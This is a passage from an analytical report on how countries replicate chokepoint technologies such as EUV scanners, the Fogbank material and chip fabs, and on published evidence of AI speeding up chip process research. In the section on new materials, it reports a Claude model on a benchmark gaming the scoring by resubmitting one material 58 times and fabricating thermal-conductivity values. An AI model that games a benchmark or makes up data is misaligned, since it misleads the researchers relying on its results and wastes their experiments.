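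Events since then have partly tested this. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, and many of the people who learned from them have retired. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the official in charge of the weapons programme says the remaining designers who had taken a weapon from concept to service could fit in one bus. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, simulations and smaller experiments have helped the laboratories understand the physics better and train a new generation. Senior managers still say confidence in the weapons rests on expert judgement.

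Simulation and smaller experiments replaced some of the learning that used to come from full tests, but the laboratories already had proven designs and experienced staff to teach newcomers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still emphasises mentoring as the way to pass on lessons that manuals and databases don't contain. A country copying a foreign machine has to hire such mentors from the country that already has the technology.

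### How the United States had to relearn Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The United States made it until 1989 and needed it again after starting to refurbish one type of warhead in 2000. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records, almost all the experienced staff had left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

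In answers to common questions, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe but conceded that retirements had complicated the work.

The cause of the trouble makes both accounts plausible. Investigators found that a later production step depended on an impurity that the original purification process had left in the material. The original makers had never documented this or controlled for it, so even complete records from the 1980s might not have revealed it. The new plant purified the material more thoroughly, which made the final product worse. The engineers then worked out how much of the impurity they needed and added it on purpose.

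Relearning how to make Fogbank in a new plant took about two years, roughly as long as planned, although the case is often cited as a disaster of lost know-how. The NNSA had planned to open the plant in March 2005 and allowed two years to test and perfect the process there. The plant opened about a year late, and the agency says it has made good Fogbank since spring 2008. GAO points out that the late opening almost exactly matches the one-year delay to the warheads, and it blames the delay on an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules.

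The cost overrun was also modest, at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited. But the agency was remaking its own product and had years of earlier pilot-plant experiments to build on, advantages that a foreign competitor would not have.

### Intel's rule: copy everything

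A manufacturer that doesn't know which details matter can try to copy them all. Intel adopted a rule called "Copy Exactly" after it found that a process that worked well in one of its fabs often gave lower yields at first in another. Under the rule, a new fab copies everything that might affect the process, down to the length of pipes, unless this is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. Engineers then compare the two fabs in stages, checking first the gases, chemicals and power that reach each tool, then the tool's behaviour, then the films on the wafer and finally the finished chips.

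Copy Exactly would probably have prevented the Fogbank problem, because a replica of the old plant would have left the impurity in. But the method also makes engineers copy many details that don't matter and keeps them from freely improving the process at a single site.

A country under export controls can't use this method for much of its equipment. The method requires the same machines from the same suppliers and an original that engineers can inspect whenever the copy behaves differently. CXMT, for example, had Samsung's settings but not all of the same machines.

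### How long a transfer takes when the holder helps

Two recent chip factories roughly indicate how long it takes to transfer a process when its owner wants the transfer to succeed. TSMC built a fab in Arizona for its own 4-nanometre process. Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM, although Japan's own fabs had not advanced beyond about 40 nanometres.

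| | TSMC Arizona | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|
| Project announced or company founded | May 2020 | August 2022 |
| Construction started | April 2021 | September 2023 |
| First test wafers | April 2024 | by July 2025 |
| Volume production | end of 2024 | planned for 2027 |
| Yield | comparable to Taiwan's, according to TSMC | none published by the end of 2025 |
| Staff exchanged | about 600 American engineers trained in Taiwan; about half of 2,200 employees in 2024 came from Taiwan | about 150 engineers trained at IBM's site in Albany, New York |

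TSMC's Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. The company's first 5-nanometre fab in Taiwan, which used a closely related process, took a little over two. TSMC originally planned to start production in Arizona in 2024, but announced a delay to 2025 because it could not find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. So the missing know-how included how to build and equip a fab, as well as how to run one.

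Once the Arizona fab was running, its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, the head of TSMC's American business said in October 2024. So tacit knowledge can move to a new country with little loss, but TSMC moved hundreds of people along with it, used the same kinds of machines, and had been making similar chips since 2020.

Rapidus is closer to a country learning something new. It showed working transistors about three years after its founding, which is fast. But IBM gave up its own chip factories in 2015, so IBM can teach Rapidus a laboratory process but has much less recent experience of volume production to share. If Rapidus meets its target, it will have reached volume production in about five years, with IBM's help and an EUV scanner from ASML.

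These times are a rough lower bound for a country reproducing a fab process without the holder's help, though a country that builds as quickly as Taiwan might take less than three years. Neither project had to reproduce the machines. For a scanner or a mirror factory, the five to ten years that ASML needed for its recent projects are a better guide.

### Has technology become harder to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, security researchers Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that imitation takes longer than it used to and no longer saves time or money. They compare Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete in 1906, with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. China's stealth fighter entered service around 2017, about 12 years after the American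 F-22, and they argue that China was still struggling to match American performance. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) draws out the implication that industrial espionage is worth much less than before.

They attribute this to complexity. Their War on the Rocks article, *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, says that extremely small mistakes can make a modern weapon system fail. To see why the number of parts matters, suppose a machine has 100,000 parts, like an EUV scanner, and works only if none has a serious flaw. If each part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious flaw, about 37% of machines will work at the first attempt. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, only about one machine in 22,000 will. Real machines tolerate many flaws and engineers fix others, but an imitator with slightly worse suppliers can still face far more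 debugging. Interactions between subsystems add to the work, since a machine with 100 subsystems has 4,950 pairs that could interfere with each other.

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the argument in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal. Two cases are weak evidence for a historical trend, and fighters are hard to assess because outsiders know little about how well the Chinese ones perform. China also started from a much weaker industrial base than Imperial Germany, whose industry was among the best in the world. The Soviet bomb also fits the theory poorly. It dates from an earlier era, yet copying the design saved no time compared with developing the original, partly because of the war.

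China's wider industrial record also counts against the strongest version of the claim. *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (Atkinson 2024) finds that China has pulled ahead in some areas and that its firms will probably equal or surpass Western ones in many others within about a decade. A country can catch up through its own research and a large home market without copying anything exactly, so this finding doesn't directly refute Gilli and Gilli. But it does mean that failing to imitate one machine need not keep a country behind for long.

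China's faster progress in etching tools than in scanners fits the theory fairly well, though better access to fabs may explain part of it.

### Can AI do without the missing know-how?

A model trained on text can't recall what nobody recorded. No document recorded that the Fogbank process needed the impurity, and no article showed British physicists where to put the capacitor. According to Taber's (2013) review of Harry Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins believes that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any individual, so machines can't act on it as people do. One example is the craft knowledge that laboratories pass on by exchanging staff.

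That argument was stronger in 2010, before AI systems learned to use language by training on huge amounts of what people write to one another. It still partly applies to chipmaking, because engineers at ASML or TSMC share much of their craft in conversations inside the company and on the factory floor, which a rival's AI system has no access to.

But an AI system may not need to be told such details. The capacitor problem follows from a textbook formula, so a model with the circuit diagram and the pulse length could work out that a long wire would spoil the laser. Physicists in 1970 knew the formula too but did not think to apply it to the wire. Some of what looks like tacit knowledge is ordinary science that nobody has thought to apply. A system that can check thousands of such details could be very good at finding it.

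AI could also rediscover missing details by experiment. Suppose a process fails because one of 20 details is wrong. Engineers who correct one detail at a time may need 20 runs. If they can correct half of the remaining candidates in each run, and the changes don't interfere with one another, they need at most five. At two months a run, the search takes at most ten months instead of up to 40.

Engineers have used such methods for about a century, so AI would not be responsible for the reduction from 20 runs to five. AI would contribute by drawing up a better list of suspected causes, or by ranking them so well that two runs are enough, though someone would still have to carry out the runs. The benefit disappears if the real cause isn't on the list, and the search gets much longer if the fault arises only when two details are both wrong, since 20 details make 190 pairs.

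Sensor data could shorten the list. Modern chipmaking tools record pressures, temperatures and gas flows throughout each run, and engineers might use a model to find something the good wafers have in common that they had missed. This works only if a sensor measures the factor that matters or something closely linked to it. Nobody monitored the impurity in Fogbank until the investigators understood its role. A follower also has data only from its own machines, and at the start most of it comes from failed runs. The holder has years of data from working machines and can use AI to analyze it too.

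A follower may be able to avoid needing the missing know-how by using better simulation to develop a substitute. In 2000 the computer models at Los Alamos were not good enough to prove that a substitute for Fogbank would behave in the same way. By 2007 they had improved enough for the NNSA to start developing one. The agency still stayed with Fogbank once it could make it, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of successful nuclear tests. A chipmaker is likely to be just as cautious about replacing a proven resist with a new one, however well simulated, unless it can no longer buy the proven one.

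AI may be most useful to a country that already has some people with this know-how. The country could use an AI system to question a retired engineer for weeks, compare the answers with patents and machine logs, and follow up on every gap. Collins found that detailed technical questions drew out information that scientists had not volunteered. The Shenzhen project already films its graduates taking parts apart, and a model could turn such recordings into instructions for thousands of others. A few recruits might then teach a much larger workforce than they could in person, although interviews cannot recover details the recruits never noticed.

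## What AI has done so far for chip process research

Most published tests of AI on chipmaking processes have used simulators. The strongest results from 2026 on real equipment are a mirror coating made in a laboratory and better monitoring of the water and cooling systems in Intel's factories. No published study seems to have measured whether AI speeds up replicating a whole chokepoint technology, so the evidence covers single tasks within that work.

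Many of those tasks are searches for a process recipe. An etching tool may have ten settings, and if each had only ten possible values, there would be ten billion recipes. Engineers can usually test only about a hundred.

### Lam Research's etching game

In 2023 Lam Research, an American maker of etching tools, published a study of a contest between process engineers and algorithms (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*). The task was a simulated etching of a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose settings such as pressure, plasma power and gas flow, and the simulator calculated the shape of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, roughly what the wafers, measurements and machine time would cost in a laboratory.

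| Player | Cost of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Best of six engineers | $105,000 |
| Algorithm alone | $739,000 (a single run) |
| Best engineer, then algorithm | $52,000 (median of 100 runs) |

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. They were given no information about etching and began with 32 random recipes, each with only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of meeting the target. Only 13 of their 300 runs beat the best engineer. Lam stopped the other runs at $105,000, except for one that it let continue to $739,000, which paid for tests of 385 recipes at the game's prices.

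The combination worked because the engineers and the algorithms were good at different parts of the search. Engineers used their knowledge of plasmas to get close to the target quickly, but then struggled to get every measurement right at once. They nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many together. Changing so few probably made the last part harder for the engineers, because the settings affect one another near the target.

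The timing of the handover mattered a great deal. When the engineer handed over very early, even the better algorithms beat the engineer's solo result in only 42% or 43% of runs. When the engineer handed over late, much of the money had already been spent on fine-tuning that brought little progress. At the best handover point, the best algorithm beat the engineer in 99% of runs, according to *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*, a set of slides from Lam (Gottscho, 2024). The engineer also told the algorithm which ranges of settings to search, and this alone made a random recipe about 90 times more likely to succeed.

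Halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time. The engineers tested four recipes per batch on average, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches. The algorithms tested only one recipe per batch. If the engineer had spent $20,000 before the handover, that would have paid for four batches, and the algorithm's $32,000 would have paid for another 16. The total of 20 is almost the same as the engineer's 21. A government in a hurry would care more about the number of batches than the money, so it would want an algorithm that can propose several recipes at once.

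Kanarik and colleagues expect the best point for an expert to hand over to an algorithm to come earlier when a fab only has to retune a known recipe for a different machine. CXMT was in roughly that position with Samsung's DRAM recipes, so an algorithm might have saved it more than it saved Lam's expert. But CXMT had hundreds of steps to adjust, while Lam's game had only one, and a fault in one step may not show up until several steps later.

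### Language models and atomic layer deposition

Unlike Lam's algorithms, a language model is trained on textbooks and papers about the process, so it could do some of the engineer's work as well. Yanguas-Gil (2026) tested this in January at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and reported the results in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*. The tests ran agents, AI systems that take an action and use the result to choose the next one, on a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition.

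In each cycle of this layer-by-layer process, the reactor lets in one gas, which sticks to the surface until it fills the available sites. The reactor then clears out the rest and lets in a second gas, which reacts with the first. Too short a dose leaves sites empty, and too long a dose wastes gas and time. The agents had to find the shortest doses of the two gases that still gave nearly full growth. They ran on two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5, and repeated each task ten times. The table shows averages for two of the five simulated processes.

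| Process | First guess for each dose | Trials, o3 | Trials, GPT-5 | Share of full growth, o3 | Share of full growth, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gases react fast | 0.2 seconds | 13 | 11 | 97% | 97% |
| Both gases react fast | 2 seconds | 9 | 5 | 99% | 99% |
| Both gases react slowly | 0.2 seconds | 26 | 18 | 92% | 86% |
| Both gases react slowly | 2 seconds | 10 | 8 | 99% | 99% |

Across most conditions the agents needed 10 to 15 trials, about as many as human researchers report for similar work. A poor first guess for the slow process more than doubled the number of trials and also gave a worse result. The shape of the growth curve probably explains why. If the second gas is plentiful,

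growth = full growth × (1 − e^(−k × dose time))

where k measures how fast the first gas reacts. With k at 1 per second, a 0.2-second dose gives 18% of full growth, 2.5 seconds gives 92% and 5 seconds gives 99%. An agent that works its way up from 0.2 seconds sees huge gains at first and then small ones, so it can easily stop too early.

Results also varied a lot between runs of the same task. For the slow process with the poor first guess, GPT-5's recommended dose of the first gas averaged 2.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds. In one set of ten runs with o3, three ended with a recommendation that the agent had never tested. A laboratory could catch such mistakes by running the agent several times and testing the final recipe, but that would use up some of the trials the agent had saved.

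The agents did worse when the process was faulty. Yanguas-Gil added a background reaction that made the film keep growing however long the dose lasted, so no correct dose existed. The agents detected the fault in three to six runs out of ten, depending on the strength of the reaction. Their reasoning was mostly sound, but when they missed the fault, they had not tried doses long enough to reveal it. Engineers debugging a copied machine face many faults of this kind, where they don't know at the start that anything unusual is happening.

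A hint about the gas or the expected growth cut the average number of trials on one process from 21 to about 14. This suggests that an AI system with a company's own records would do better than these agents, which started with almost no information. Newer models may also do better than o3 and GPT-5.

*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews a related test that used the software that controls a real deposition tool, but scored only the commands, not any film. When the request named the gases, nearly every model could turn it into the right command. When the request named only the film, the models had to work out which gases would produce it, and their scores ranged from 0.39 for GPT-3.5 to 0.96 for o3, out of 1. They did worse on processes that seldom appear in the literature and on counterintuitive chemistry. A follower is likely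 to need help with such processes, because holders don't publish their best ones.

### Mask corrections with VPEvolve

Light blurs as it passes through a scanner, so chipmakers must correct for this by making the pattern on the mask different from the one they want on the wafer. A recipe for these corrections can include tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular shapes, and a rule that fixes one spot can spoil another. SMIC depends heavily on these corrections because it prints advanced chips with DUV.

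*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) describes an agent that writes and revises these rules. It reads process manuals, examines the places with the largest errors, edits the recipe and runs a lithography simulation. After each trial it records what it learned for later use. The researchers tested it on 20 small pieces of chip layout based on an academic 45-nanometre design kit, with ten trials for each. They measured the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position.

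| Method | Average worst error, gate layer (nm) | Average worst error, first wiring layer (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Best competing agent | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| VPEvolve without records of earlier trials | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 | 15.7 |

Bayesian optimisation did badly mainly because it could only adjust existing settings, while the agents could write new rules. Most of VPEvolve's improvement remained when the researchers removed its records of earlier trials, so the manuals and layout analysis probably contributed more than those records did.

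The average error was already under 1 nanometre at the start, so VPEvolve mostly repaired a few bad spots. That is still useful, because one bad spot can ruin a chip, but an error of 15.7 nanometres on the wiring layer is still large. No human engineer took part, so the study can't show whether the agent is faster or better than the engineers who do this work now. All the errors are also software predictions, and nobody printed the corrected patterns on a wafer.

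The work came from ShanghaiTech University and two other Shanghai organisations, but the agent ran its trials on Calibre, a licensed tool from the German company Siemens, and improved only how that tool is used. Without Calibre, a Chinese fab would need domestic software that predicts printing just as accurately, and would have to calibrate it with measurements from its own wafers.

VPEvolve also gives little evidence that a lead in general AI helps with this task. Its main results came from Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small Chinese model that anyone can download. Li and colleagues repeated the test with six other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and the worst error was larger with all six on both layers. The comparison isn't quite fair to the American models, because the researchers used cheaper versions and turned their reasoning down or off.

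### A mirror coating on a real machine

The strongest result from real hardware comes from *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent wrote the recipes for a machine that deposits multilayer mirror coatings, the kind that EUV optics also need. The work used Anthropic's Claude models and a Chinese-built machine, and took place mainly at a joint institute of Zhejiang University and the University of Illinois.

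The coating had 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair meant to be 6.85 nanometres thick. The layer pairs in an EUV mirror are close to that thickness but are made of molybdenum and silicon. The agent used deposition rates from the laboratory's records to calculate how long to deposit each material. The coatings on the first two mirrors were about 20% too thick because carbon was being deposited about 30% faster than the records indicated.

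The agent used those two results to work out a new rule:

thickness = rate × (exposure time − dead time)

It estimated a dead time of about 6 seconds and deposition rates of 0.0552 nanometres a second for carbon and 0.0472 for ruthenium. To get 6.85 nanometres per pair, it chose 103.6 seconds for carbon and 37.3 for ruthenium. The next mirror was 2.26% too thin. After a second correction, the error fell to 0.79%, or about 0.05 nanometres per pair. An average error of 2% would be too much for an EUV mirror, so the last mirror met a demanding standard on this one measure.

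However, the experiment involved only coating, which is easier than shaping the surface of an EUV imaging mirror. The optics institute in Changchun can reportedly already coat collector mirrors. Penkov and colleagues also measured reflection of X-rays, not EUV light.

It is also unclear whether the agent saved any time. The researchers planned to compare its mirror with one made from a new recipe written by a person, but they never made the second mirror. An earlier mirror that a person made on the machine was within 0.1% of the target thickness. People also had to amend the agent's instructions seven times, and someone stopped a run after noticing that the machine had produced no plasma. In another run, the machine coated an empty holder because the operator had left out the glass, which the agent had no way to detect.

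The agent also made mistakes. It used the ruthenium rate from the thin layers to calculate a much thicker base layer, which came out a third too thin on all four mirrors. It kept the same exposure time even after measurements showed the error. The AI itself cost $42. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the team set the pass mark before making any mirrors.

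Penkov and colleagues mention an earlier automated coating system in which a person outperformed the algorithm. The algorithm's best film had a disorder score of 182 (lower is better), while a person who followed rules drawn from the algorithm's data reached 163. In Lam's game, having the person go first worked better, so the best division of work evidently depends on the process.

### New materials and physics calculations

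A follower denied a chemical may be able to invent a substitute. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests AI models on a similar skill, proposing new insulators that conduct heat well. Such materials would make it easier to stack memory on top of logic. Seven models from 2026 proposed more than 500 previously unknown materials that met the targets in calculations based on quantum physics.

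The models also had to explain how to make each material as a thin film. Only one of the 500 had a plausible recipe, and Discovered Materials is trying to make it. For the four models with published breakdowns, the grader found that more than 90% of the recipes had flaws so serious that an expert would not try them. The grader was an AI model, though human experts had written and checked its standards.

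The models did badly at working out how to make a material, which is the skill a follower mostly needs. A follower usually knows what material it wants but has trouble making it pure and consistent enough. The test probably understates AI's ability here, though, because a recipe for a material nobody has ever made is harder to write than one for a known photoresist or gas. No comparable public test seems to exist for photoresists.

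Some of the models also cheated. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times in slightly different forms, and in another run it made up values for how well a material conducts heat. A laboratory needs to check such answers independently before it makes anything, or it will waste experiments on them.

AI is much stronger at calculations with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each, and found errors in some of the human solutions. A leading expert would typically need up to a day per calculation.

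Designing a light source or a set of mirrors involves many calculations in plasma physics and optics, and AI could plausibly do most of the well-defined ones. It can also increasingly run the simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that carry out a complex materials simulation from start to finish. These results are good evidence that AI can speed up design, but weaker evidence that it can speed up debugging, because engineers often don't know which calculation would explain a fault.

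### AI in working chip factories

Intel has the best-documented use of AI agents in working chip factories. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) reports 30% faster detection of faults in ultrapure water supply systems, 15 to 20% less work for technicians, and savings of more than 120,000 working hours a year, equivalent to about 60 full-time jobs. The agents look for unusual sensor readings, suggest a cause and draft a repair order. People have to approve high-risk actions.

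Intel's agentic AI system covers water, cooling, gas and chemical supplies but not the machines that process wafers, according to the Korean news report *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026). A fault in these supplies can contaminate wafers or stop a production line, so quicker detection is valuable. The report says the system saved about $7.5 million a year in a single case. But Intel has not published any effect on yield, and its factories were already running before it introduced the agents.

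The 30% figure is somewhat doubtful. Intel's paper presented it as a measured result in January, and the Korean report in October attributed it to the previous eight months. In between, SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, wrote in its announcement of a September event that Intel was "projecting" the same figure. Intel may have measured it in a small trial and then used it as a forecast for the rest of its factories.

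The evidence on failures on the wafer itself comes from public and computer-generated images. *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) describes a set of agents that identify the type of defect, suggest a cause and write a report in 48 seconds. Experts can take several hours to review the images and write such a report, and the full investigation takes days to weeks. The agents identified the right type of defect in 92% of 140 test images, but a third of the study's image collection was computer-generated. Another AI model judged the quality of the explanations, so the study doesn't show that the agents find the real cause. Even if they did, physically examining the chip would still take up much of the investigation.

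### Why testing becomes the bottleneck

Gottscho's slides give an idea of how much slower real experiments are than simulated ones.

| Way of testing an etching recipe | Time per recipe | Cost per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Real wafer | half a day | $1,000 |
| Physics simulator | 8 minutes | $0.11 |
| AI model trained on the simulator's results | about 1 millisecond | far less than a cent |

Lam needed about 240,000 simulations, worth $30,000, to train the fastest version. An AI system can then search millions of recipes in an hour, but it will find good ones only if the simulator resembles the real process. Engineers have to etch and measure real wafers to check that. They need the most data near the target, where small differences between the simulator and the machine matter most.

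Measuring can take longer than etching. To measure deep holes, engineers have to cut the wafer open and look at it under an electron microscope. According to the slides, the microscopy takes 12 to 120 hours, and processing the images takes up to 24 more.

Suppose that in each round of an experiment, planning takes an hour, etching takes half an hour and measuring takes 48 hours. An AI system that planned instantly would shorten the round by only 2%. To save much more time, it would have to reduce the number of rounds. Gottscho thinks measurements inside the tool could be 100 times faster. That would cut measuring to about half an hour and the round to about two hours, half of it spent on planning. Better sensors would save a lot of time even without AI, and they would also make AI planning more useful.

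Scientists in other fields report a similar shift. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their list of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The survey relies on the scientists' own impressions and isn't specific to chips, but it supports the view that when AI makes ideas easier to generate, more of them wait to be tested.

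Better simulation could eventually remove some of this work. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, an article from February 2026, forecasts that fabs will do most experiments virtually and use real wafers only for occasional checks. This is more plausible for a holder than for a follower, because a follower has far less data from working machines to calibrate a simulator.

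### Evidence for each stage of replication

Recipe tuning belongs mainly to integration and debugging, the third of the five stages, because it is part of getting a process to work. The table lists the closest evidence for each stage.

| Stage | Closest evidence | Simulated or real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Physics calculations (Chandra and colleagues); new insulators (Discovered Materials) | Calculations only | A design that someone has built |
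| Parts | Mirror coating (Penkov and colleagues) | Real machine in a laboratory | An EUV mirror; a comparison with people |
| Integration and debugging | Etching (Kanarik and colleagues); deposition (Yanguas-Gil); mask corrections (Li and colleagues) | Simulators | Real wafers; debugging of a whole machine |
| Customer qualification | None | – | Everything |
| Volume production | Water and cooling systems (Bradley and colleagues) | Working factories | Wafer-processing tools; yield |

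Published results probably understate what the best-equipped companies can do with AI. Toolmakers and chipmakers have good reason to keep such results secret, so the gaps don't mean that nobody is using AI for these stages. Most of the academic studies also used cheap or older models, although the mirror-coating agent ran on leading ones.

The empty row for qualification is harder to explain away, because a supplier that got its product approved faster would have a reason to advertise it. AI could reduce the number of attempts by helping a supplier find out why a sample failed, as Samsung had to do with its HBM. Measuring that would require comparing suppliers with and without AI over several attempts, and each HBM attempt takes more than two quarters, so even a study that began in early 2026 would have few results yet.

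## How much time AI could save: a worked estimate

An estimate of the time AI could save has to start from how long replication has taken without much AI. The table shows the time from the start of each effort to production, or to the planned production date if the work is unfinished.

| Case | Time to production | Main obstacle | Working example? | Did the holder help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV scanner | 18 years from its own first prototype work | Light source, optics, weak demand | No | There was no holder; US laboratories and customers helped |
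| China's EUV scanner | Unfinished; prototype after about 6 years | Imaging mirrors, source power | Only old parts and former ASML staff | No |
| China's immersion DUV scanner | 25 years, if SMIC uses it in 2027 | Parts, access to working fabs | Yes | No |
| CXMT's DRAM | 7 or 8 years | New factory and workforce, adapting the recipe | Yes, with a leaked recipe | No |
| CXMT's HBM3E | About 3 years, if mass production starts in 2027 | Stacking | Yes | No |
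| South Korea's hydrogen fluoride | 6 months | Purity | Yes | No |
| South Korea's advanced photoresist | 3.5 years | Formula and customer testing | Yes | No, but Japan kept selling |
| Fogbank | About 2 years in the new plant | An impurity nobody knew mattered | Yes | The agency was remaking its own product |
| TSMC's Arizona fab | 3.5 years | Trained staff | Yes | Yes |
| Rapidus | 5 years, if it meets its 2027 target | Experience of volume production | A laboratory process | Yes |

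Almost every follower had a working example, so having one can't explain why some took six months and others 25 years. Help from the technology's holder seems to matter more, but the two projects that had it also bought their machines from the usual suppliers, which may have sped them up too.

The follower's starting position explains more of the differences. Soulbrain was already building its hydrogen fluoride plant when Japan imposed its curbs, and CXMT had a DRAM business before it tried HBM. The start dates are also partly a matter of choice, especially for China's immersion scanner, where we could count from the start of SMEE's work or Yuliangsheng's.

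### Thinking time and physical time

A simple model divides each stage of the work into thinking time and physical time. Thinking time covers calculations, design, software and deciding what to try next, while physical time covers making parts, building factories, running tests and waiting for things to wear out.

total time = thinking time / s + physical time / e

Here s is how many times faster the thinking goes with AI, and e is how many times faster the physical work goes because of parallel tests, better-chosen experiments, money and robots.

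The illustrative example below assumes a country would need ten years to replicate an EUV scanner without AI. The split of that time between thinking and physical work is a guess.

| Stage | Years | Share that is thinking | Thinking years | Physical years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Parts | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Integration and debugging | 2.5 | 40% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
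| Qualification and volume production | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 10 | 43% | 4.3 | 5.7 |

The next table gives the total time in years for different values of s and e.

| | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 4 | e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 10 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| s = 3 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| s = 10 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Instant thinking | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Once s reaches 10, making AI think even faster saves at most another five months, while doubling e from 1 to 2 saves almost three years. Even if thinking took no time, a country would need an e above 11 to finish in six months. With s at 10, thinking would take five of those six months, and e would have to be about 80.

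The value of s depends on the task. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, or an s of about 1.2 in a 40-hour week. At that rate, the ten-year effort would still take 9.3 years. For well-defined physics calculations, s is already much higher. A value of 10 across all the thinking in a hardware project would require AI that could do most of an engineer's desk work, including diagnosis.

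If thinking made up 70% of integration and debugging instead of 40%, the result for s = 10 and e = 1 would fall only from 6.1 years to 5.5.

The ten-year starting point matters more, and it is probably too short. AI Futures Project considers China's EUV prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC began 5-nanometre production with EUV 12 to 14 years after those machines, which would put China's equivalent in 2037 to 2039. A second method uses the 23 years from the founding of the EUV LLC consortium to TSMC's production, and gives 2038 to 2044. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports UBS analysts' view that China is about where ASML was in 2004 and is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade. But the ASML intervals include delays caused by weak demand, and a government could avoid those delays.

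Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 interview that ASML needed five to seven years to take EUV from a working laboratory system to mass production in a fab. The example allows only 4.5 years for integration, qualification and volume production combined. If these stages took seven years, the whole effort would take 12.5 years by ordinary means and 7.9 years with s = 10 and e = 1.

### What could speed up the physical work

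AI Futures Project expects AI to help with lithography through better simulation, automated laboratories and more learning from each experiment. It doesn't quantify the effect, which it calls a large source of uncertainty. Published figures exist for some factors that could raise e, though most come from other industries.

The best-studied way AI could save time is by choosing experiments better. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tests of laboratories in which an algorithm picks the experiments and machines carry them out. In the median result, the algorithm needed one-sixth as many experiments, but the comparison was usually with picking them at random, which engineers don't do.

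Comparisons with people are rarer and less consistent. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, a ratio of about 1.3. The advantage probably grows when there are more settings to adjust. In a test with ten settings, based on recorded chemistry results, 50 expert chemists did better than the algorithm over the first five experiments. The algorithm overtook them by the 15th and found the best recipe within 50, while none of the chemists found it. In a study of electrolytes, random sampling was apparently 1.3 times as efficient as a human, and an algorithm was six times as efficient as random sampling. If both figures refer to the same target, the algorithm was about eight times as efficient as the human.

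These searches used working equipment to find a better material or recipe. A half-debugged scanner gives much noisier results. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise sharply increased the number of experiments needed for the most complicated searches.

Running tests in parallel can save only a limited amount of time. Suppose each attempted fix for a fault has a one in three chance of working. Engineers who try one fix at a time need three rounds on average. With four machines they can try four fixes at once, and at least one will work about 80% of the time, so they need an average of 1.25 rounds. Four times the hardware makes them 2.4 times as fast. Even a hundred machines could not make them more than three times as fast, because each fault takes at least one round. If a second fault appears only after the engineers fix the first, they also have to work through the faults in order.

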